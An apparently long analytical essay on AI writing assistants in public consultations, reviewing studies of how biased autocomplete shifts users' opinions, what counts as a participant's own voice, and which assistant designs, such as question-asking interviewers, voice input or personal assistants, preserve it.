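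That would help explain why so few noticed any influence. Only 10% of participants whose opinion matched the assistant's suggestions, and 30% of those whose opinion conflicted with them, disagreed that the suggestions were balanced. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the shift.

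### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work to five other topics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. In the second, where the assistant used GPT-4, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, voting rights for felons or fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal on the first two topics and conservative on the other two, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. For example, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant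 who typed "In my view," and received a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

Participants then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". In the first experiment, people who had used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. That is about an eighth of the scale. An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one step, or that one in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes. If many people moved one step, a council counting supporters and opponents could see a large change, because some undecided people would become weak supporters.

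In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could see how each person's answer changed. People who used the assistant moved towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions in the first experiment shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text. Williams-Ceci's quote in the article is less clear. She says that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could describe the average for everyone. If Dolan is right that these participants moved closer to the assistant's position, the result is stronger than it looks. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so one would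 expect those who accepted none to be further from its position than the control group.

Again, most people didn't notice. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message measurably reduced the shift, just as warnings about distorted text hadn't changed how British writers edited their paragraphs.

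These warnings may still have had a small effect. If the control group and the three assistant groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 270 people. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a warning's effect if it prevents the whole shift, but not if it prevents only a quarter of it.

### Why writing might change a mind

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether opinions shifted simply because the suggestions contained good arguments. In the first experiment, a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who had the autocomplete.

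Reading the arguments therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though the comparison isn't perfect. A list is easy to skim, while suggestions keep appearing and fit the sentence the writer has just begun. The researchers also became more cautious about what the comparison proves. In their preprint's abstract, they concluded that the influence came partly from people putting biased views into their own writing. In the published abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, they say only that greater access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence.

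Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that arguments gradually convinced people. Posts written with an assistant favoured its side from the first sentence, and the difference didn't grow as people wrote more. However, this is evidence about the posts rather than the writers' opinions, and one persuasive suggestion at the start could produce the same pattern.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three theories from psychology in which the act of writing matters. Each makes a prediction that could help distinguish it from the others.

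| Theory | How writing changes the opinion | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Biased scanning | The writer thinks mainly about one side's reasons, which then come to mind more easily | The shift shrinks if people list the other side's reasons before the survey |
| Self-perception | The writer infers an opinion from the text, much as a stranger would | People without a firm opinion shift most |
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer has argued for something they doubt, and adjusts the opinion to match | People whose text contradicts their earlier opinion shift most |

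Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. Interviews provide some evidence for the first theory. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a biased GPT-3 assistant, then watched a replay of each session with the person who wrote it. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped looking for their own ideas and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another reported thinking less and less about the benefits.

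Checking that each suggestion is true does little to protect a writer from a one-sided selection of true statements. If the teacher sees five accurate sentences about crowded pavements and none about commuters who buy breakfast from the carts, he may agree with all five. He'll feel in control because he could have rejected any of them. One of the 19 participants noticed that their text had moved away from their original neutral position but didn't mind, because they could have removed the suggestions.

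Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. If people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65% higher. Some of this link probably arises because the assistant continues what people have already written, so a text about loneliness leads to more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids most of this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, but that comparison includes text they accepted from the assistant.

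Of the three theories, biased scanning fits this evidence best, especially if people who accepted no suggestions also changed their minds, because their essays contained none of the assistant's sentences from which to infer an opinion. But self-perception remains possible, because the suggestions may have changed what these people wrote themselves. Some interviewed writers rejected a suggestion but later returned to its idea, for example to argue against it.

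### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

The assistants in these co-writing experiments were much more one-sided than an ordinary one. Jakesch and colleagues first put a single hidden instruction at the start of the text, but when people argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 did too. They had to add a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep it on its assigned side.

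Without such instructions, autocomplete might mostly strengthen opinions that people already hold. The vendor's first sentence would prompt suggestions against the ban, while a shopkeeper who complained about the smell would get suggestions in favour of it. The teacher might be most at risk, since the side he happened to mention first could determine which reasons he saw next. Unmodified models' edits to political posts also tend to favour certain positions, so they won't always match the writer's opinion.

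No published experiment seems to have given people an unmodified writing assistant and then measured their opinions separately from the text. The closest evidence comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which tested conversations with voice assistants in an experiment with more than 600 participants. One assistant argued that matters had gone "too far", another that they had not gone far enough, and a third was "non-directive". Compared with people who had no conversation, those who talked to the non-directive assistant shifted by 0.37 points on the opinion scale, about as much as those who talked to the "too far" assistant (0.38 points), but in the opposite direction.

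An assistant can therefore shift opinions without being instructed to. However, the comparison group didn't talk to anyone, so some of the shift may have come simply from discussing the issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests models in close to their default configuration and has a better control group, which talks to a chatbot about travel. This accounts for the effect of chatting with an AI, but not for the effect of spending several minutes thinking about a policy.

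*DeliberationBench* also compares changes of opinion after conversations with AI to those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. This comparison is useful because people can change their minds without being manipulated. If an assistant told the teacher that, according to the council's own survey, the taxi rank caused the crowding, he'd have a good reason to oppose the ban. The council would have more reason to worry if the assistant moved people's opinions in a direction that a balanced discussion would not.

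Ordinary chatbots may also adapt to people more than people adapt to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tested standard and personalised chatbots and found that participants' opinions moved only slightly during a conversation, while the chatbots' answers changed considerably and the gap between the two narrowed. A model's overall political leaning is a poor guide to its influence on a particular question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model could be liberal overall but conservative on climate change, so a researcher who expected it to make users more liberal on that topic would look for a shift in the wrong direction.

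It's also unclear how long the effects last, because both co-writing studies measured opinions soon after the task. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis on conversations with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade and legal markets for kidneys, found that most shifts were still present after a week. But that chatbot was trying to persuade people, and most participants had probably thought less about kidney markets than the vendor has about her pitch at the station. In a consultation, even a brief shift could matter, because the teacher only has to agree with the text until he submits it. Small shifts might add up if he uses the same assistant every week, but the co-writing studies covered only a single session.

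### Hesitant writers and less fluent ones

Nobody seems to have tested whether less fluent or less certain writers change their opinions more. These are different groups, since the vendor has a firm opinion but isn't fluent, while the teacher writes fluently but is unsure. Self-perception theory predicts a larger shift for the teacher, because people with weak opinions have more reason to infer what they think from what they wrote.

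The vendor might also be at risk because autocomplete appears when the writer pauses. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a pause of about one and a half seconds was enough. Someone who has to search for an English word will pause more often and see more suggestions. One trained writer in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues deliberately typed fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing, which the vendor can't do. She may also be more likely to accept a suggestion without editing it, since less educated participants in the Argentine experiment more often pasted in the assistant's text unchanged. But a suggestion she only half understands may not persuade her.

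Researchers could test this by measuring fluency and certainty first, then comparing how far each group's opinions shift, but they would need many more participants than the existing experiments had. If less fluent writers shifted by 0.3 standard deviations and fluent ones by 0.1, the difference to detect would be 0.2. With 500 people using the assistant and 500 writing alone, and half of each group less fluent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13, so the experiment would probably miss it. In practice, the sample would have to be larger still, or recruited differently, because less fluent writers may make up much less than half of it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 57% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so far fewer than half are likely to have struggled with writing as the vendor does.

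## When is an assisted text still the participant's own voice?

The vendor chose all 24 words of her comment herself, but they express her views poorly. If the council refused assisted comments in order to hear people's own voices, it might learn less about their views.

### Help that institutions already accept

Some institutions have rules about who may help people who struggle with writing. The U.S. Code's *Voting assistance for blind, disabled or illiterate persons* lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read or write choose anyone to help them except their employer, an officer of their union or anyone acting for either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a Texas case, describes this as a right to help free from undue influence. By that standard, a council that wants to ban food carts is a poor choice to run the vendor's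 writing assistant.

Courts have stricter rules for interpreters. According to the Alaska Court System, an interpreter must convey exactly what a person said and also put that person on an equal footing with people who understand English. If a witness is articulate in Spanish, a good translation does both. But if she struggles to explain herself in any language, a precise translation of her confused answer leaves her at a disadvantage.

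The Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure* (2021) forbids interpreters to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" what a witness says. They must keep obvious mistakes, and they may not guess what an unclear answer meant. An interpreter who doesn't understand must tell the court, which can ask the witness to explain. Even an assistant that only corrected the vendor's grammar would break these rules.

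Lawyers can do much more for people who represent themselves. The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007) concludes that they may draft these people's court papers without telling the court. This replaced the association's 1978 position that the court should at least know that a lawyer had helped. State ethics committees were divided on the question. In support of the new position, the association quotes Jona Goldschmidt's argument that a complaint that lacks an essential fact should fail whether or not a lawyer drafted it.

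That argument works less well for consultations. A court can test the facts in a complaint against evidence, so it matters little who worded it. In a consultation, the comment itself is often the evidence. Nobody will question the vendor about her morning customers, so if an assistant invented them, the council would probably never find out.

### Turning a story into an argument

Sharoff proposes using AI to turn personal stories into structured arguments because official forums "often privilege formal reasoning". This is closer to a lawyer's help than to an interpreter's. If the vendor had told an assistant about her mornings, it might have written: "Moving vendors 100 metres from the station would end most morning sales, because commuters have only ten minutes between bus and train. Off-peak permits would not replace this income."

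Sharoff doesn't report a test of this idea. iDem, the project he describes, works mainly in the opposite direction, using language models to simplify official texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. This shows that official language is a barrier, but not that models can convey a personal story in that language. Sharoff asks which features of storytelling and argument models can reproduce.

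One of his own examples suggests how rewording could lose meaning. In academic English, "how quickly cracks grow in glass" becomes "glass crack growth rate", a technical term that doesn't spell out how its parts are related. Similarly, "nobody comes" could become "reduced pedestrian footfall". Officials would know where to file the comment, but they wouldn't learn that the people who don't come are commuters with a train to catch.

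Some political theorists would object even to a perfect conversion. In her 1997 essay "Against Deliberation", which Levine quotes at length, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation calls for talk that is rational, contained and about a shared problem, and so shuts out talk that is impassioned, extreme or based on particular interests. People who already speak in the approved way then look like better democrats. The lawyer wrote about proportionality and the vendor about her own living, so by the standard of deliberation the lawyer seems more public-spirited, whatever his motives.

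Young (2000), in *Inclusion and democracy*, calls the vendor's problem internal exclusion. As Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, Young's external exclusion keeps people out of a discussion, while internal exclusion lets them in but gives their words less weight because they don't speak as others expect. Young argued that dispassionate speech isn't neutral, since people can use it to disguise their own interests. She also noted that people accused of lacking neutrality mostly come from less powerful groups. Her remedy was to change how people listen. Participants, she wrote, "should not privilege specific ways of making claims and arguments".

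Sanders's and Young's criticism applies to Sharoff's proposal, although neither was writing about AI. If an assistant turns the vendor's story into an argument, the council can go on listening only to arguments. The vendor has the extra work of finding an assistant, explaining herself to it and checking a draft in a style she hasn't mastered. Another vendor who sends in a plain story may look worse than before, because everyone else's comments have become more formal.

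Institutions can ask their readers to do more of this work. US courts hold papers by people without lawyers to "less stringent standards", a phrase from a 1972 Supreme Court decision that the American Bar Association cites. A council could likewise tell its officials to look for the point in an unclear comment. But the vendor has to reply before the consultation closes, and her council may not have changed by then, so a structured argument may be her best chance of being understood.

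Levine offers another reason not to give up on formal argument. Giving reasons may favour privileged people, who are good at it or can hire lawyers, but refusing to give reasons is also a privilege. He points out that autocrats say "Because I said so", and that ordinary people have often demanded reasons from those in power. An official can thank the vendor for her moving story and do nothing, but one who has to justify the decision will find it harder to ignore a clear explanation of why off-peak permits won't work.

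Sanders was more pessimistic, writing that "some people might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are," however skilfully they express them. Neither Sharoff's proposal nor better listening to stories fully answers this concern. If officials discount the vendor because she is a vendor, an assistant can't help her by improving her argument, but it can help if the problem is a missing explanation. The evidence that models respond more to a comment's substance than to its spelling gives some reason to think that a missing explanation is often the problem, though this evidence comes from models and not from officials.

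### Three tests of ownership

Suppose the vendor does use an assistant. We could call the text her own voice if she endorses it, if she would have written it herself with more skill or time, or if the reasons in it came from her. Each test captures something important but can give the wrong answer.

When people sign petitions or open letters that others wrote, we usually accept that these express the signers' views, because the signers endorsed them. Under this endorsement test, we also treat the vendor as the person who knows best what she means.

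However, people can endorse the opposite of what they said minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral and political statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. For example, in a statement about government surveillance of email, "ought to be forbidden" had become "ought to be permitted". The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. More than half of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected.

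People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed reversals more often, so the vendor would probably spot a comment in favour of the ban. But even among answers at the ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. The participants also had less reason to be suspicious than someone using an assistant, because they thought they were reading their own answers. The experiment shows that approval can be weak evidence of a person's opinion, but not that people will approve anything an assistant writes.

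In a newer experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. They were judging unfamiliar answers to someone else's questions, so they probably cared less than a participant would about her own comment. More worryingly for consultations, Wu cites earlier research in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed their voting intentions. Approving an assisted text may therefore help to give a participant the opinion it expresses, even if she didn't hold it before.

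Writing assistants can also shift a writer's opinion before she approves the text, and she may approve it easily. The British writers studied by Röttger and colleagues mostly preferred the AI paragraphs and edited fewer than a quarter of them. Asking people whether a text is theirs doesn't settle whether it is in their own voice either. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a study in which people felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but still called themselves the authors.

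The test of skill or time does not rely on approval. It compares the assisted text with what the vendor would have written if she had gone to school for longer, had a free afternoon or been able to use her first language. This fits the purpose of writing help, which is meant to remove an obstacle and leave everything else alone.

Nobody can observe what she would have written. Skill and time also change people's opinions, not just their prose. With a law degree, she might have cared more about proportionality and less about her regulars. With another week, the retired teacher might have made up his mind about the carts, but that doesn't entitle an assistant to decide for him. A narrower test would change only her ability to express herself and keep her knowledge and opinions fixed. The assistant would then need to know her reasons, and the best way to find them out is to ask her.

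Personalizing the model may not solve this. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of using a communication aid whose AI learned from the user's own past messages. For someone who types slowly, such an aid could offer a sentence she would have written anyway, or one that only sounds like her. The paper notes that some users of another system felt uncomfortable when its responses blurred the line between their own voice and the machine's. The vendor's past messages may show how she talks about her customers, but not what she thinks of a proposal she read this morning.

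The test of reasons depends on where the content came from, and its advantage is that one can often check this. If the vendor's notes mention the morning trade but not tourism, and the draft mentions tourism, the model added that point.

But people get reasons from others all the time. The lawyer took his point about the taxi rank from the council's traffic survey, and the vendor may have first heard about off-peak permits from another trader. If borrowed reasons didn't count as one's own, hardly any comment would pass the test. A text can also pass the test and still misrepresent the vendor. An assistant could use only her reasons but put the cleaning first, leave the morning trade until the last sentence and omit how strongly she feels.

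A more sensible test would be whether the participant understood and believed a reason before she submitted the text, wherever she first met it. This is fairer to people who learn something from an assistant, but harder to apply because it again depends on her judgement. The council would also have a practical problem if 50 vendors sincerely adopted the same argument from the same assistant, because all 50 would hold it but it would have come from one source.

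### From a grammar fix to a bare rating

The tests agree about some forms of help and disagree about others.

| Help | Can she judge the text? | Would she have written it with more skill or time? | Did the reasons come from her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Not without help | She did, in another language | Yes |
| Paragraph from notes | Partly | Perhaps | Those in her notes |
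| Paragraph from a bare rating | Partly | Nobody knows | No |

A text with corrected grammar is clearly still the participant's own voice if only the grammar has changed, but some AI corrections change more than that. If the vendor writes a full comment in her first language and a tool translates it, the ideas, their order and their strength are all hers. But she may be unable to read the English version, so her endorsement of it means little. She has to rely on the translator, much as a witness relies on a court interpreter. That is why the Indiana Courts make interpreters swear to interpret truly and impartially, and have a procedure for correcting mistakes on the record. With translation, then, the accuracy of the tool matters more than the participant's approval.

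A paragraph that the assistant writes from notes is harder to judge. Suppose the vendor enters "11 years, morning trade, I clean", and the assistant writes, "Having served commuters for 11 years, I depend on the morning trade, and I show my commitment by keeping the area clean." Every fact is hers, but she didn't say that she depends on the morning trade or that the cleaning shows commitment. Perhaps she mentioned the cleaning because the council would otherwise have to pay someone else to do it. The links between facts are part of an argument, and notes usually leave them out. This may be one reason why bullet points protected the British writers from distortion only a little more than a bare rating did.

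When the assistant has only a rating to work from, the vendor may still honestly endorse the paragraph it writes, and she has as much right to send it as to sign a petition. But the council should treat it like a signature and count only one more opponent, because the paragraph's claims about the local economy are not something she knows or even thought of.

Endorsing a comment can therefore be enough for a participant to send it as her own, but it doesn't make everything in the comment her evidence. The council needs to know only that she agrees with the position if it is counting supporters and opponents, but it needs to know which facts she supplied if it wants to learn what will happen at the station. Asking what she would have written with more skill or time is the least useful test in practice, because nobody can check the answer in the difficult cases.

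### Better comments, worse average

Even if assistance makes every comment more faithful to its author, it can make the council's overall picture less accurate, because some errors cancel out across many people and others don't.

Suppose 400 residents write without help, and readers misjudge each person's support for the ban by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If these errors are independent, some people will seem too favourable and others too hostile, and most of the error will disappear from the average. If an assistant also shifts everyone in the same direction, that shift remains, however many people take part:

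typical error in the average = √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *b* is the shared shift, *s* is the typical size of the independent errors and *n* is the number of people. Without help, *b* is 0 and *s* is 20, so the error is 20/√400, or 1 point. Now suppose an assistant reduces the independent errors to 5 points but shifts everyone 3 points towards the ban.

| | Typical error for one person | Typical error in the average of 400 |
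|---|---|---|
| Without help | 20 | 1.0 |
| With help | 5.8 | 3.0 |

With help, each resident is much better represented, but the average is three times as far off. If real support averaged 49, the council would see 52 and might conclude that residents leaned slightly in favour. No resident would have been wrong to endorse a comment that was 3 points off. With these figures, help makes the average more accurate in groups of up to 41 people and less accurate in larger ones.

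The same thing can happen to reasons. Suppose five vendors know about the ten minutes between bus and train, and each has a 60% chance of leaving it out when writing alone. The chance that all five leave it out is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Now suppose they all use one assistant, with a 30% chance that it cuts the point from every draft as a minor detail. Each vendor's chance of getting the point across rises from 40% to 70%, but the council's risk of never hearing it also rises, from 8% to 30%.

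Using several assistants would help only if they made different mistakes. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all significantly changed readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of 20 scales, and no two models had significant opposite effects on any scale. But a shared tendency to exaggerate doesn't necessarily change the average, because the shifts on the two sides can cancel out.

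People shared errors before AI, because neighbours repeat one another's arguments and campaigns hand out template letters. Hedden argues in *Should juries deliberate?* that jurors should not discuss a case, partly because their judgements are then no longer independent. But neighbours hear different conversations, while one popular assistant could influence comments from people who have never met.

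Unassisted errors can't be assumed to be independent either, because poor expression can skew many comments in the same direction. The vendor's comment makes her objection sound weaker than it is, and other vendors may have the same problem. If summaries overlook informal comments, as Sharoff fears, many of the same people would be affected again.

Suppose 100 of the 400 residents are less fluent opponents of the ban, and their comments make them seem 20 points more favourable than they are. If everyone else's errors cancel out, the average will be 5 points too favourable (20 × 100/400). An assistant that corrected this error but shifted everyone by 3 points would give the council a more accurate average, off by 3 points instead of 5.

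The effect of poor expression on the average depends on who writes poorly. If less fluent people were equally common on both sides and all sounded milder than they felt, their errors would mostly cancel out. But in a consultation on food carts, the people who find writing hardest may well be the vendors who would lose their pitches, in which case the errors would fall mostly on one side.

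## Which kinds of help keep the benefit with the least loss of voice?

The vendor left out the most important fact, and what she wrote is hard to follow. An assistant can help with either problem, but if it supplies the missing content itself, the council gets text a model generated about food carts and doesn't learn what happens at the station. So it makes sense to compare designs by how much of the content comes from the model.

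### Correcting, rewriting and drafting

Light correction adds the least to what a participant wrote. It can still change the meaning, but much less than rewriting does. Its benefit is also small, because spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference to the summaries that Kim and colleagues tested. A council has more reason to offer it if officials read every comment themselves instead of relying on summaries.

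With rewriting, a lot seems to depend on the instruction. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, GPT-5-mini rewrote the same student essays under three different prompts, and the spread of the essays' scores changed as follows:

| Instruction | Variance in cohesion | Variance in depth of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the essay | −78% | −47% |
| Rewrite it in your own way | −69% | −52% |
| Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments, improve the links | −68% | +89% |

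Participants may need more than better prompts. The third prompt asked for counterarguments that many students hadn't made, and the essays grew from about 3,200 characters to 5,100, so much of the new depth must have come from GPT-5-mini. The vague request to "improve" also changed the essays considerably. On five scores for structure, the improved essays were on average more than twice as far from the students' originals as from essays the model had written without seeing any student's text. Telling the model to write in its own way moved them only slightly further.

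When the model drafted from notes, it distorted readers' impressions of the British writers nearly as much as when it drafted from a rating alone. Drafting from a full paragraph distorted them less, but people who can write a full paragraph need the least help.

### An assistant that only asks questions

An assistant could also just ask the vendor questions, such as when most of her customers come, why they wouldn't walk 100 metres, and whether an off-peak permit would help. Her answers, in her own words, would then be the comment. The model would influence which topics she covered, but she would supply every fact.

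Nobody seems to have tested a writing assistant of this kind. The closest evidence comes from surveys in which a chatbot asks follow-up questions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans in July 2024 about topics such as the economy and the country's most important problem. For a third of them, a chatbot built on GPT-3 could ask one follow-up after each open question. Someone who had typed "Economy and inflation", for example, was asked why these were the most important problems.

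People who were asked follow-up questions wrote more. Coders who didn't know which group each answer came from found this group's answers more specific and more likely to include reasons, but not more complete or easier to understand.

Follow-ups didn't make the answers more distinctive. Barari and colleagues measured how far the mix of words in each answer differed from the mix in everyone's answers, and this difference stayed the same or shrank. The measure may understate what follow-ups added, because a three-word answer almost always has an unusual mix of words, while a longer one tends to look more typical even if it contains a fact that nobody else mentioned. It also doesn't distinguish the vendor's ten minutes between bus and train from ten minutes of anything else.

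Follow-up questions had almost the same effect on the amount and variety of wording in all the demographic groups that Barari and colleagues compared. This suggests that the questions help everyone about equally and don't narrow the gap between less and more educated people. But these measures are counts of words, and 20 extra words from a less educated participant could still matter more to a council than 20 extra words from a lawyer.

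Follow-up questions also lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six, and about 13% of people dropped out, compared with 7% in the control group. The extra dropout didn't differ detectably between groups, but anyone who quits a consultation partway through has no voice in it.

A skilled human interviewer might do better than a chatbot. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared the two in written chats. Answers averaged 150 characters with human interviewers and 112 with the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. But the human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read each answer and write the next question, while the AI took three, and the AI collected roughly 48% more text per minute. A council with several thousand respondents can't provide human interviewers for them all, so for most participants the alternative to an AI interviewer is a blank text box on a web page.

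Much depends on what the assistant asks. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), AI systems interviewed people in Germany about migration for around ten minutes each in autumn 2025. Most participants said the conversation captured their views better than a standard survey. Yet among every party's supporters, claims and judgements made up more than half of what people said, and anecdotes only 9% to 11%. If the vendor's assistant asks what she thinks of the ban, she will probably say it is unfair. To find out about the morning trade, the assistant has to ask what happens on an ordinary morning.

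*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a platform where an AI interviewer talks to each participant for 45 minutes about their background, experiences and policy beliefs. The system keeps concrete experiences separate from stated opinions. The interviewer follows a fixed script of questions, which limits how far it can introduce its own opinions. Few people would do a 45-minute interview about a ban on food carts, but a council could run a five-minute version that still separates experiences from opinions.

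A script can also make comments more alike, even when they are all true. If it asks every vendor about lost income, the council will get a hundred comments about lost income. Questions can also influence opinions even when the assistant takes no side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, people shifted their views after talking to a "non-directive" voice assistant. The council would also have to retest its script whenever it changed models. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5, released shortly before their study, with their existing instructions, but it lost focus and asked too many questions, so they used GPT-4o, with which they had already tested the instructions.

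### Speaking instead of typing

The vendor may explain herself well to her customers every day. If she could speak her response to the consultation instead of writing it, she wouldn't have to worry about spelling, and she could easily add that everyone is in a hurry before the train.

Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two. The median participant produced 556 words by voice and 222 by typing, in shorter sentences and plainer language. Some of this difference may reflect who stayed, since dropouts were concentrated among people assigned to speak, and some may reflect the different models the two versions ran on. Among those using voice, 44% reported some difficulty giving answers, compared with 21% of those who typed. Most people given the choice typed.

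Spoken answers can be much longer than written ones without containing much more information. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites an earlier study in which spoken answers to follow-up questions were about three times as long as written ones but contained only 0.3 more themes on average. It also cites a 2015 experiment with 634 people, in which interviews by text produced more differentiated answers and more admissions of things people would rather hide, so a vendor whose permit has lapsed might prefer to type.

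It's still unclear whether less educated people gain most from speaking. It seems plausible, because speech removes an obstacle that the lawyer doesn't have. But a transcript of someone talking is the kind of informal text that Sharoff expects summarisation models to handle badly. Unless the council checks that its software can handle transcripts, the vendor may be penalised for talking normally instead of for writing poorly. It seems sensible to offer speech as an option but not to require it, since requiring it would exclude people.

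### What shared and personal assistants converge to

Another way to protect people's voices is to give each person an assistant that learns from their own writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, July 2026) analyzes mathematically how this would affect style. It does not cover the effect on reasons or opinions.

They describe each person's style as a set of shares. To keep it simple, suppose there are only two kinds of phrasing, plain ("nobody comes") and official ("footfall would decline"). The vendor would like 80% of her phrasing to be plain and the lawyer 20% of his. Each time they use an assistant, their own style moves part of the way towards a target:

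target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures conformity. So 1 − λ does the same job as *m* in the earlier formula, except that what changes here is the person's habits over many uses and not a single text. Where people end up depends on the assistant:

- If everyone shares an assistant whose style never changes, each person settles at their target. The difference between any two people shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles.
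- If developers keep retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing, its style drifts to the average of what the users prefer, provided that they all conform equally. The differences between people still shrink to 1 − λ.
- If each person has their own assistant, which learns partly from that person (a share ρ of the new material) and partly from everyone, the differences shrink to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ).

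With λ at 0.6 and a shared assistant that starts with 30% plain phrasing, the vendor and the lawyer end up here:

| Assistant | Vendor, plain phrasing | Lawyer, plain phrasing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, fixed | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| Shared, retrained | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Personal, ρ = 2/3 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personal, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

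Retraining a shared assistant makes it more like its users but doesn't make them differ more from one another. A personal assistant preserves more variety the more it learns from its own user. If it learns only from the crowd (ρ = 0), it preserves no more variety than a shared one. In simulations with 100 writers, Thejaswi and colleagues found about three times as much variety when assistants learned only from their own users (ρ = 1) as when they learned only from the crowd, though they chose the settings to illustrate the mathematics, not to match real people.

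All of this assumes that people have an unchanging preferred style that they never completely abandon, which is why some variety survives even with a shared assistant. If people came to prefer the assistant's style, λ would be 1, and everyone who used the fixed assistant would end up writing identically.

In the version of Thejaswi and colleagues' model where writers choose λ for themselves, they conform too much. Each writer gains from sounding clear and official, loses something by not sounding like herself, and likes to be distinguishable from others. With weights of 3, 1 and 1 on these motives, everyone chooses a λ of 2/3, although the group would be better off at 1/2, because nobody takes into account that their own distinctiveness also benefits others. So if official prose is taken more seriously, advice to "keep your own voice" probably won't have much effect.

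A personal assistant may serve less fluent participants such as the vendor poorly, because it learns from what she writes, which may be far from how she would like to write. If the scale measured fluency instead of plain phrasing, the same arithmetic would apply, and at ρ = 2/3 a personal assistant would preserve two thirds of the gap, compared with 40% for a shared one. It would have to keep "nobody comes" as her voice and correct "100 metre" as a mistake. It would also need some of her writing to learn from, and the council has only 24 words.

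Experiments on personalized writing assistants have mostly measured how writers feel about the result. In *Who Owns the Text?*, a study of 176 people with degrees, writers' sense of ownership was about 0.9 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale when they wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions. Matching the suggestions to the writer's own style recovered 0.43 points of that drop and did not change the quality of the text. Participants wrote different kinds of text with and without AI, such as a cover letter and an email, which may explain part of the drop.

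Personalising the content, however, can weaken writers' sense of ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read articles, highlighted passages and wrote an essay. When the AI based its suggestions only on their highlights, rather than on the full articles, people highlighted more, but used the highlights to feed the AI. They also edited less and felt less ownership. If an assistant writes only from the vendor's notes, she might likewise end up mainly providing notes for it to use.

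### A personal assistant for emails

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, built an assistant for delicate emails, such as declining an invitation from a senior professor. It combines questions with personalisation:

1. The user says what the email is for, and the program asks about things like how well she knows the recipient and which emotions she wants to avoid causing.
2. It writes a draft and divides it into parts, such as the greeting and the justification. Each part has labels for what it is trying to do, for example how much detail the excuse gives. Changing a label rewrites only that part.
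3. When the user edits the text, she can say why, and the program offers the same change in later emails. One person saved a correction that made thanks to a supervisor less gushing.
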